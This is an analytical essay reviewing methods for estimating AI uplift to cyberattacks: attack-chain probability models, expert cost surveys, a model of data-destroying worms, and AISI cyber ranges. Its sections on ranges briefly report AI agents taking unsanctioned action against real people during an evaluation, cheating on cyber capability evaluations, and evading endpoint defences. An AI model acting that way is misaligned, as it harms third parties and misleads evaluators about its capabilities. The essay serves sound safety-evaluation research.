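More detail doesn't always make a chain more accurate. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark, but that splitting a step can lose information. An expert may know roughly how often state groups get into defence companies without being able to list every way they do it. If evaluators replace that overall estimate with estimates for three named methods, they leave out any other methods the expert had implicitly included. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the small steps, so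 the combined estimate may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

The team stops splitting a step once an expert can estimate it and the step covers all the ways AI might affect it. They also leave a step whole if there is data on how often attackers succeed at it but not on how attackers do it.

They checked whether expert review would catch mistakes by giving one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and checked whether he would notice a wrong number. A missing step may be harder to notice because the reviewer has no statement to object to. The team could test this the same way, by deleting a step before sending the chain out for review.

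### From steps to damage

SaferAI's formula for expected annual harm multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. The chain provides the probability of success. Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI may change them for different reasons. It could increase the number of attackers by attracting people who would not otherwise have attacked, and the number of attempts by letting existing attackers work faster.

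The probability of success follows from the product rule:

*P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …*

An attack's chance of success is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all companies are poorly defended, and an attacker succeeds at each of two steps with probability 0.9 at those companies and 0.1 at the rest. Across all companies, each step succeeds half the time. But an attacker who has completed the first step is probably inside a poorly defended company, and will complete the second with probability 0.82. The attack therefore succeeds 41% of the time, while multiplying the two overall rates, 0.5 and 0.5, would give an estimate of 25%.

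SaferAI asks experts to estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming that the attacker has succeeded at the previous one. These estimates can be multiplied together if the experts understand the assumption to mean that the attacker has completed all the earlier steps. If they forget the assumption and give an overall success rate for each step, the product will usually be too low, and the error will be larger for longer chains.

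For a worked example, take an invented ransomware attack with five steps, at which the attacker succeeds with these probabilities:

- getting into the network: 0.6
- running malicious code: 0.5
- gaining administrator rights: 0.8
- reaching the important machines: 0.5
- encrypting the files: 0.7

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives 0.084, so about one attempt in twelve succeeds. If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year and a successful attack does $500,000 of damage, there are 84 successful attacks and $42 million of damage a year. The table shows what happens if AI changes some of the probabilities, or if the evaluator has left out a step.

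| Case | Probability of success | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.084 | $42 million |
| AI raises one of the 0.5 steps to 0.75 | 0.126 | $63 million |
| AI raises every step by a tenth | 0.135 | $68 million |
| No AI, with an omitted step of 0.5 restored | 0.042 | $21 million |
| Omitted step restored, and AI raises one of the original 0.5 steps to 0.75 | 0.063 | $31.5 million |

Raising the chance of success at every step by a tenth helps an attacker slightly more than raising it by half at one of the hardest steps. A developer that looks only for a large improvement at a bottleneck could therefore miss small improvements across the whole attack that together matter just as much.

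Leaving out a step with a 0.5 chance of success doubles the estimated damage. If AI has no effect on that step, the omission doesn't change the uplift as a ratio, and the overall chance of success still rises by half. This is a good reason to trust relative estimates more than absolute ones. But if AI also raises the missing step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, the true uplift is 2.7 times, while the evaluator who left out the step reports 1.5 times.

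SaferAI also saved its experts' time by not asking them about any factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%. AI can increase the probability of such a factor by at most 18%, so ignoring one is fairly harmless, but ignoring three could hide an increase of up to 63% in their combined probability.

### Retries, other routes and partial success

Real attackers often try again. With two independent tries at a step that has a 0.5 chance of success, an attacker has a 0.75 chance of getting through, which is the same improvement that AI made in the second row of the table. An AI model that is no better than the attacker's existing tools could have this effect just by working fast enough to allow a second try. But a second try helps only if the first failed by chance. If the company has already fixed the flaw, the attacker will fail again, and every try gives the defenders another chance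 to notice.

When an attack uses the same tactic more than once, SaferAI asks experts for a single probability that covers every use. For instance, an intruder may need to move between machines several times, and a method that worked once will probably work again. Experts have to account for both the repetition and this correlation in their heads, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some accuracy to keep the question simple.

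Evaluators also need to define what counts as one attempt. If the experts include retries in the probability of success, but the statistics on attempts count each retry separately, the formula counts retries twice.

SaferAI assumes that the attacker must succeed at every step in the chain, but an intruder who can't get administrator rights might buy an administrator's password from another criminal. The OR combination can represent alternative routes within the same tactic. A single chain can't represent a route that skips several tactics, so the estimated probability of success will be too low. The estimated uplift could be too low if AI opens up a new route, or too high if AI improves a step that attackers already know how to avoid.

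Partial success matters most in attacks with more than one way to cause harm. In the worked example, 12% of attempts reach the final step and 3.6% fail there, and the formula assigns no damage to those failures. But if the gang copied the files before trying to encrypt them, it can still threaten to publish them. Evaluators could treat theft without encryption as a separate outcome with its own damage, although the experts would then have more to estimate. Murray and colleagues treat each tactic as either a success or a failure, and leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't essential.

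These simplifications might partly explain a discrepancy in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). For an attack that takes over a network's domain, the paper multiplies estimates for each phase and also gets 0.084. Its other estimate of the same completion rate is 0.60, about seven times higher, based on the performance of AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview in a cyber range (a simulated network). The paper leaves the gap as an open question and does not use the lower figure to calculate harm.

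The estimates for each phase may be too pessimistic, perhaps because they ignore retries or because someone multiplied overall success rates as if they were conditional. The cyber range may also be too easy. A useful next step would be to record how often runs that reach each phase complete it, and compare that rate with the estimate. This would at least show where the two methods disagree.

### Google DeepMind's survey of costs

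Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in the resources an attack takes. They began with Mandiant's reconstructions of real attacks and listed the obstacles in most of their attack types. For phishing, these were gathering information about the target, creating the malicious payload and delivering it. For malware, they included writing the code, evading detection, getting it onto the victim's systems, keeping it there and communicating with it. These lists cover most of an attack, so they don't help much in deciding what to test first. The team therefore asked experts to estimate costs.

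They chose thirteen attacks that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. They excluded anything before 2010 so that the defences would be reasonably modern:

- Critical infrastructure: Stuxnet (2010) and the attack on Ukraine's power grid (2015).
- Destruction and ransomware: WannaCry (2017), NotPetya (2017) and the attack on Ireland's health service (2021).
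- State espionage: Duqu 2.0 (2015), the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (2015), SolarWinds (2020) and the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft (2023).
- Data breaches: Target (2013), Anthem (2015), Equifax (2017) and Marriott (2018).

Ten offensive security experts, all from Google, each took two cases. For every phase, they read a detailed description of what the attacker did and achieved, then estimated how many days of work a median-skilled security expert at Google would need to replicate it without AI. They listed direct expenses such as hardware separately. They gave their estimates as ranges and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. They also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need, since the original attackers may have wasted effort.

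Seven cases each had estimates from two experts, who read each other's estimates and reasoning and could revise their own. Six cases each had estimates from one expert, who received anonymous feedback from a second.

The team converted the days of work into dollars using an annual salary of $500,000, or about $2,000 per working day. They called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

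| Phase | Times a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Weaponization and reconnaissance were the most common bottlenecks. Bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in the major data breaches than in other attacks.

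The average percentages seem to cover all the attacks in the sample, although Rodriguez and colleagues describe them as averages across the scenarios where each phase was a bottleneck. That description can't be right for the percentages, because a phase has to reach 10% to be a bottleneck and four of the averages are below 10%. The percentages also add up to about 100%, as expected if they cover all the cases. So weaponization seems to take about 36% of the cost of a typical attack in the sample, and presumably more in the attacks where it is a bottleneck.

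The 10% threshold is also low. If all seven phases cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck, so how the phases rank is more informative than which ones are labeled bottlenecks.

The figures for actions on objectives depend heavily on SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier. Without it, the phase's average share of an attack's total cost falls from 17.6% to 11%, and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all thirteen cases, the final phase of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million and made up 97% of that attack's total. The dollar column would therefore be very misleading about where attackers usually spend their effort. The percentages are safer because each case counts equally, however expensive it was.

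It is also unclear how much the peer review affected the results. The paper says the team converted the "initial" estimates from days to dollars, and "initial" might mean before the experts revised them.

### Replicating an attack is not the same as inventing it

The experts in the survey knew what the attackers had done and that it had worked, while the original attackers had to discover what would work and may have made failed attempts that don't appear in any description.

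The cost of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, suggests that the survey understates, perhaps by a lot, what attackers spend on discovery, which is one of the things AI might make cheaper. Halstead and Righetti collected estimates that put the cost of developing Stuxnet's malware and exploits at $3 million to $20 million. If Google DeepMind's averages cover thirteen cases, the survey's figure for weaponization comes to about $2.7 million for all of them together. The comparison is rough, because the Stuxnet estimates may include work that the survey assigned to different phases.

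All thirteen attacks also succeeded, and a phase that stops most attackers can seem to take little effort when only successful attacks are studied. A deceptive email might take an hour to write and fail 95% of the time, while malware might take months to build and then work reliably. The malware is the bottleneck if phases are ranked by effort, but the email is the bottleneck if they are ranked by likelihood of failure.

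In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues prefer likelihood, which they think may apply to more kinds of risk. Their rules for choosing steps show how much likelihood and cost can differ. Weaponization and reconnaissance were the most costly phases in Google DeepMind's survey. They roughly match Resource Development and Reconnaissance in ATT&CK, the two tactics that SaferAI sometimes sets to 100%. An evaluator could therefore conclude from Google DeepMind's survey that these phases are the main obstacle, and from SaferAI's work that they are no obstacle.

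The harm formula can reconcile the two measures. A costly phase limits how many people attack and how often, while an unreliable phase lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If AI made weaponization free, an attacker with a fixed budget and the survey's average costs could afford about 56% more attacks. Making reconnaissance free would allow about 24% more, but neither change would make any given attack more likely to succeed.

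This calculation assumes an attacker who could already do the work. A Google security expert may need months to write complicated malware, but a hobbyist may never manage it, so the bottleneck for a hobbyist could be much tighter than the survey suggests. The survey also covers only some of the attack types that Google DeepMind wanted to track. For example, none of the thirteen cases was a denial-of-service attack, so the bottlenecks the team listed for that type are still based on the first analysis.

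### One kind of attack in depth

Halstead and Righetti model worms that destroy data. A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

They divide the work of building such a worm into developing what they call an elite exploit and doing everything else. An elite exploit requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator rights, and works against more than 10 million systems.

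Halstead and Righetti derived this division from the history of two attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed an elite exploit called EternalBlue, which a group called the Shadow Brokers stole and published in April 2017. WannaCry used it four weeks later, and NotPetya used it at the end of June. In the dataset Halstead and Righetti rely on, these are the only major worm attacks since 2009. The attacks followed a sudden increase in the supply of exploits, which is fairly good evidence that a shortage of exploits had been holding attackers back.

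Prices also suggest that most individual professional hackers cannot write elite exploits. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while a ransomware payload like WannaCry's sells for about $1,000. If the many thousands of individual professional hackers could write elite exploits, the price would presumably fall sharply.

The evidence is weaker on how much harder the exploit is than the rest of the attack. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. The number of analysts isn't publicly known, so Halstead and Righetti assume one, three or five, which gives roughly 12 to 60 months of work. With similar guesses, they estimate that the rest of WannaCry took 3 to 25 months. On these estimates, the exploit took about two to four times as much work as the rest, and it probably also required rarer skills.

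They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about each stage. The table gives the median estimate, from the survey's second wave, of the probability that an actor could complete each stage within a year. For the second stage, respondents assumed the actor already had an exploit.

| Most advanced operation the actor can carry out | Elite exploit: experts | Elite exploit: forecasters | Everything else: experts | Everything else: forecasters |
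|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| OC2 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 7% |
| OC3 | 1% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| OC4 | 27% | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| OC5 | 94% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Both groups thought the exploit was at least as hard as the rest of the attack for every kind of actor. Halstead and Righetti describe it as harder by an order of magnitude or more in many cases, but in these medians the gap is that large only for the weaker actors. At OC3 and OC4, it is a factor of about 1.4 to 5. Only four experts answered in this wave. Respondents had also read a short version of the report, without its probability estimates, which presumably presented the attack in the same two stages.

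### What the detail adds

Studying a single case closely can show why a bottleneck exists. Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations of the 2017 attacks. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to write elite exploits until the leak supplied them. Or they may already have had such exploits but saved them for espionage, because an exploit loses most of its value once a worm has revealed it. They had less reason to hold back a leaked exploit, which was going to lose its value anyway. AI could remove the bottleneck in either case, by supplying the skill or by making exploits so plentiful that attackers no longer mind using them up. But an evaluator who measures only whether an attacker can write an exploit would miss the second explanation.

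Even after EternalBlue became public and removed the bottleneck, the rest of the work was evidently not easy, at least in the few months before most systems had been patched. Any hacker could have used the exploit, yet states carried out both major attacks. The state group that wrote WannaCry also made numerous errors.

This matters for the capability threshold that Halstead and Righetti propose, which is AI enabling 25% of OC2 actors to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. They give such an actor about an 8% chance of completing the rest of the worm within a year. Ignoring the difference in time, about 2% of OC2 actors could then do both. If the AI also raised the chance of completing the rest to 80%, the figure would be 20%. They think an AI model that writes elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming too, but that difference is why an evaluator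 should test both.

Expert reviewers raised a different problem, which is that an attacker might not need an elite exploit at all. They suggested three other routes:

- a worm that combines many weaker exploits
- a worm that needs some action from users but still spreads widely, for instance through popular websites
- a worm that uses AI to change its own code as it spreads

Halstead and Righetti left these out of their model, but they accept that AI might make one of them possible before it can write elite exploits. A developer that waits for the elite-exploit threshold could then act too late.

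The calculation is also simpler than SaferAI's. For each class of actor, Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability that it is able to launch a worm by the probability that at least one member would be willing to. They combine the classes to get the chance of at least one attack in a year. If one class has a 10% chance of attacking and another has 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected harm from the first attack. They stop at the first because it might prompt better defences or inspire imitators, and either would change the odds of a second. They now think they should have included the number of actors as a separate factor, like SaferAI does.

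They deliberately kept the model simple, citing evidence that simple forecasting models often do at least as well as complicated ones when data is scarce. Each extra factor also gives the researcher another choice that outsiders can't easily check, and errors compound. If experts overestimate every factor by 10%, the estimate from a three-factor model is 33% too high, while the estimate from a ten-factor model, like SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies, is about 160% too high.

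To check the model, Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the risk directly, without going through the stages. A large difference between the results could have meant that the model was missing a route or a step. Under the model, reaching the threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm attack. In the direct estimates, the median expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The two results cover different quantities, so they can agree only loosely, and the people who gave the direct estimates had read the same briefing.

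One detailed case can't show whether its bottleneck is typical, but SaferAI's nine scenarios can be compared with each other. In them, AI gave the most help with Execution, Impact and Initial Access, although the results varied a lot within each tactic and came largely from language models. Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because they seemed to depend on one narrow skill. They expect espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure to depend on a much broader set of skills, so a poor score on exploit development would be much weaker evidence about those attacks than about worms.

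## Whether test tasks and networks resemble real targets

Evaluators can't have a model attack a real hospital, so they have it attack a puzzle, a piece of software or a simulated network. How well the results apply to hospitals depends on how closely the test target resembles a hospital's systems.

### Turning a step into a test

Suppose a threat model includes a step in which a criminal group controls one employee's computer and has to find the server that holds the company's backups. To test an AI model on this step, an evaluator has to choose which skill to measure, build an environment to test it in, decide what the AI model starts with, judge how hard the task is, and define success.

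For the first choice, evaluators can use a list of skills from Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* divides offensive skill into five main capabilities:

- gathering intelligence about the target
- developing tools and malware
- using tools, including ordinary programs already on the victim's machines
- operational security, which means staying hidden during an attack and hard to identify afterwards
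- gaining access, whether through software flaws or by deceiving people

Irregular distinguishes these capabilities from domains, which are the environments where attackers use them, such as mobile phones or industrial control systems. Finding the backup server and researching a company through its website are both intelligence gathering, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a test has to match the step in both capability and domain. The taxonomy also lists a few "strengths", such as access to a major software company's internal documentation, that let an attacker hit far more victims or much harder ones.

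Irregular's list of skills leaves out planning and general coding because neither is unique to cybersecurity. It also leaves out recruiting people and buying things on criminal markets. These omissions keep the list manageable, but Irregular observes that poor planning commonly holds AI systems back, so evaluators could test every skill on the list and still miss what stops a model from completing an attack.

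In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) criticizes capture-the-flag tasks for running mostly on Linux servers, although company networks are full of Windows machines. The tasks typically have only a few machines, and each can reach all the others, so the solver can map the whole network quickly. On a real network, attackers would have to get past firewalls, search through irrelevant files and follow leads that go nowhere. Puzzle designers leave this work out because contestants would find it boring. Ghanem thinks it probably includes the bottlenecks where the difference between people and models matters most.

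The evaluator then decides what information and access the model starts with. If the prompt names the backup server, the model does not need to find it through reconnaissance. AISI's ranges assumed that the attacker was already inside the network, since there are many ways to get in and the institute was more interested in what happens next. That is a reasonable choice, but it means that success on these ranges provides no evidence about whether a model can get in by phishing.

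A test's realism also depends on the tools and computing budget the model is given. In one exercise, AISI gave models access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Making a test more realistic can therefore make it less safe, but evaluators who cut off internet access in response will measure a weaker attacker.

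Success is easy to define in a capture-the-flag task, because a program can check whether the model returned the hidden string. But that check doesn't show how close a failed attempt came, or whether the model could do anything useful with what it found. Evaluators can add checkpoints, or check for an effect such as data leaving the network. They also have to check how the model succeeded, because if it got the answer through a fault in the test, they may credit it with a skill it never used. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

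### Testing one obstacle or the whole attack

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes two ways of connecting tests to a threat model. A bottleneck assessment tests a specific capability that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm. A threat simulation enacts a large part of the attack from end to end, often comparing people who have the AI model with people who don't.

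A model's failure on a bottleneck assessment is reassuring only if the experts chose the right bottleneck. The model might still help attackers in a way that nobody tested, or attackers might combine it with a second model that is good at what the first does badly. Threat simulations don't depend on choosing the right bottleneck, but they cost much more. The Forum suggests running simulations occasionally and using the results to work out what score on a bottleneck assessment should cause concern.

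Simulations remove some obstacles that real criminals face. Organisers give participants a goal and the equipment to pursue it, both of which a real criminal has to find. Participants in a cyber simulation don't have to worry about arrest.

When a model attacks a range alone, there is no group without AI to compare it with, so the completion rate doesn't measure uplift. The rate is also weak evidence of how much the model would help a skilled attacker.

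### Puzzles, real software and ranges

The 96 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, working out how a program functions without its source code, and breaking cryptography. They are easy to repeat and grade. However, the solver knows that a solution exists, while an attacker facing a well-maintained server doesn't and has to decide when to give up. Contestants also publish solutions to public puzzles, and those solutions may end up in a model's training data, so AISI commissions its own puzzles.

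A second kind of test uses flaws in real software. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and evaluators can ask a model to find or exploit a flaw that somebody has already reported. The flaw is realistic, but the report may be public, and by then most careful companies will have installed the fix.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite avoids this problem by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Evaluators give the model an objective they can verify, but they don't plant a flaw or plan a route to the objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These results are better evidence of an ability to find unknown flaws than results from puzzles. However, they are evidence about products, and a company that runs a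 vulnerable product may still be hard to break into. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the target may have had no flaw that anyone could find and exploit.

Unlike puzzles, cyber ranges include a company network, so the model has to connect one step of an attack to the next. Ranges are expensive to build and evaluators have few of them, so AISI treats comparisons between models on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its puzzles.

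### AISI's 32-step range

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April 2026. It has about 20 machines in four sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and requires the model to combine reconnaissance, exploitation, stolen credentials and movement between machines.

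According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building AISI's ranges. The designers arranged the vulnerabilities so that each part of the attack leads to the next. Specialists who break into networks for a living are well placed to make such a path plausible, but they may also make it unusually tidy because they know it has to lead somewhere. Comparing the 32 steps with records of real intrusions would help to check whether the path is realistic.

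The figure of 20 human hours is AISI's own estimate, and its posts on the results don't mention timing anyone on the range. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two without anyone noticing. That would undermine any claim that a model did 20 hours of expert work, though it wouldn't affect the rate at which models complete the attack.

Completion rates rose during 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

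| Model | Completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If attempts are independent, three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six successes with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance, although the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

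AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. This average counts progress made in failed attempts, but the steps aren't equally hard, so completing 22 doesn't mean that a model is two thirds of the way to a successful attack. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

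The AI Security Institute concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it was given network access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools.

Failures on a range need the same careful interpretation. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that when a model stalls on The Last Ones, its progress chart doesn't show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

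### Ranges that fight back

AISI wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It then built harder ones, including Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

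The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, and its machines ran software that automatically blocked suspicious activity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI planted no route through the network, so one of the main objections to The Last Ones does not apply here. The models had to form hypotheses about the network's weaknesses, run experiments and build some of their own tools.

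However, Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, which would give an attentive team a fair amount of time to react. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade such a team.

The range also differed from a real company's network in ways its builders hadn't wanted. A router misconfiguration let the models pass off their connections as internal ones, so they could skip breaking into the outer machines before reaching protected services. AISI also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Ghanem had explained that AISI chose to nest the machines this way because it allowed more realistic networks.

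Some of the differences probably made the attack harder. Unlike real companies, Zero Energy had no employees making mistakes and no leftover old systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies unaided. The same range could therefore be too easy to represent a bank and too hard to represent a small manufacturer, so evaluators need to compare the range with the type of target in their threat model.

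Other researchers have added defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on ranges where nobody responded, and 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents were defending. In one simulated military network, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a simulated company, it only slowed the attack and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. A smaller model detected the intruder in that company after about 20 minutes instead of two hours, but then failed to defend the network properly. A range that only counts alerts therefore doesn't measure whether a defender can stop an attack. The research comes from a security vendor, Alias Robotics, and an AI defender may behave quite differently from a tired analyst with a long queue of alerts, so these percentages don't transfer directly to real companies.

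*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences on individual machines. The agents tested on it sometimes altered their malicious code to get past these defences, but they also left warning signs and struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in. The warning signs fit the NCSC's remark in March 2026, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Both findings predate GPT-6 Astra, and Zero Energy couldn't show whether the newer models are quieter.

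### How hard is a task?

A threat model might assume that AI helps a beginner do what would otherwise take an expert a day. To test this, evaluators need tasks that would take an expert a day, and they have three main ways to check how long a task takes.

The cheapest is to ask experts. AISI sorts its tasks into four bands, by the experience that a person would typically need:

| Band | Typical experience | Tasks in a 70-task subset |
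|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Experts can quickly judge how difficult a new task is, but they may underestimate how long it takes to find a solution they already know. Their difficulty labels may also fail to predict which tasks are hard for models. On FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges and 15% of the medium ones, though the samples may have been small.

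A second method is to time people doing the tasks. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks it uses to estimate the length of task that models can complete, and used expert estimates for the rest. The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them.

A few volunteers may be faster or slower than the people in the threat model, and some will give up. If the evaluator averages only the times of those who finish, a task that defeats most people can look short. Good trials are also expensive, which may be why Peters relied heavily on AI assistance instead of professional testing for his earlier human times, as he admitted in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a later study by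 the firm Lyptus Research tested with ten professional security experts.

The third method uses first solve times from public contests. Hundreds of people may attempt a puzzle, and the organisers record when the fastest team finished. Ghanem calls this a free human baseline, and researchers have used it for collections of contest puzzles such as Cybench.

The fastest time is a flawed measure of difficulty because it depends on how many teams tried. Suppose a puzzle takes the median team 10 hours, and about two thirds of teams take between 3.7 and 27 hours (a lognormal distribution). The fastest of ten teams will typically finish in about 2.2 hours, and the fastest of a hundred in about 51 minutes. The larger number of teams cuts the puzzle's difficulty label by more than half, even though the puzzle hasn't changed.

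First solve times are noisy for other reasons too. The winning team may have seen a similar puzzle recently. It may have five members, so that one hour of contest time is five hours of work. It may also have started with a different puzzle, which makes this one look harder than it was. A contest team is also a poor model of an ordinary criminal, who may not be able to solve the puzzle at all. First solve times are still useful for ranking a large set of puzzles roughly by difficulty. Evaluators who want to know how long an OC2 attacker would need should time people with similar skills, or at least use the median team's time and count the teams that failed.

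Even an exact measure of how long a task takes people wouldn't establish how hard it is for AI. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

### What a capability score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda think better tasks would solve only part of the problem. They argue that risk depends on how often attackers use a capability and how much harm results, while a benchmark measures only whether the model has the capability.

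In this framework, attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims, needs little expertise, or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it enables.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an AI system misidentifies them, as a caution. One paper on the technique, first posted in 2013, has more than 18,000 citations. But people who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases in which criminals had used adversarial examples to do harm.

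Phishing tests may measure the wrong thing even when the capability is real. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers don't waste time on anyone else. A more convincing email could therefore work less well for these scammers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their framework to attackers who use a chat assistant for technical questions and debugging. Existing tests either used questions that no real attacker would ask, such as how to make money with ransomware, or had no way to check the quality of the answers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested the leading models of the time on 100 more realistic questions and found that the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. They judged the overall risk to be moderate because this help gave attackers limited advantages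 and had limited potential for harm.

The argument has held up better than the case study. It is still impossible to work out the number of victims from a benchmark score, but models have improved a great deal since early 2025. The AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported later that year showed that some attackers were already using AI for more than asking questions. The framework also doesn't weight its factors, so two people could apply it to the same tool and reach different conclusions.

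### The case for testing capability anyway

Evaluators can reply, as defenders of if-then rules do, that a capability test only has to provide a warning early enough to act on, which doesn't require forecasting what criminals will do. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who run cheap tests during training and investigate further if a model improves unexpectedly. A model that can't get through an undefended network, even with the tools and a clear objective, probably can't get through a defended one on its own either.

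One reason to accept this reply is that evidence of adoption arrives only after attackers have the tool, and developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. Haigh expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. If a government waited for criminals to adopt such models before acting, it would lose the time that an early test gives it.

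But anyone who makes this reply accepts that a high score is a reason to investigate, not a measure of harm, and that is most of what Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted. Warning systems can also give false alarms, and a warning system for adversarial examples would have been giving false alarms for a decade.

Low scores are reassuring only if the attack requires the skill being tested, the evaluators got the model to do its best, and no human attacker can supply what the model lacks. AISI didn't measure how much the models it ran on Zero Energy could help a person. A test also no longer works as a warning once every new model passes it. Models went from first completing The Last Ones to completing it almost routinely in about three months.

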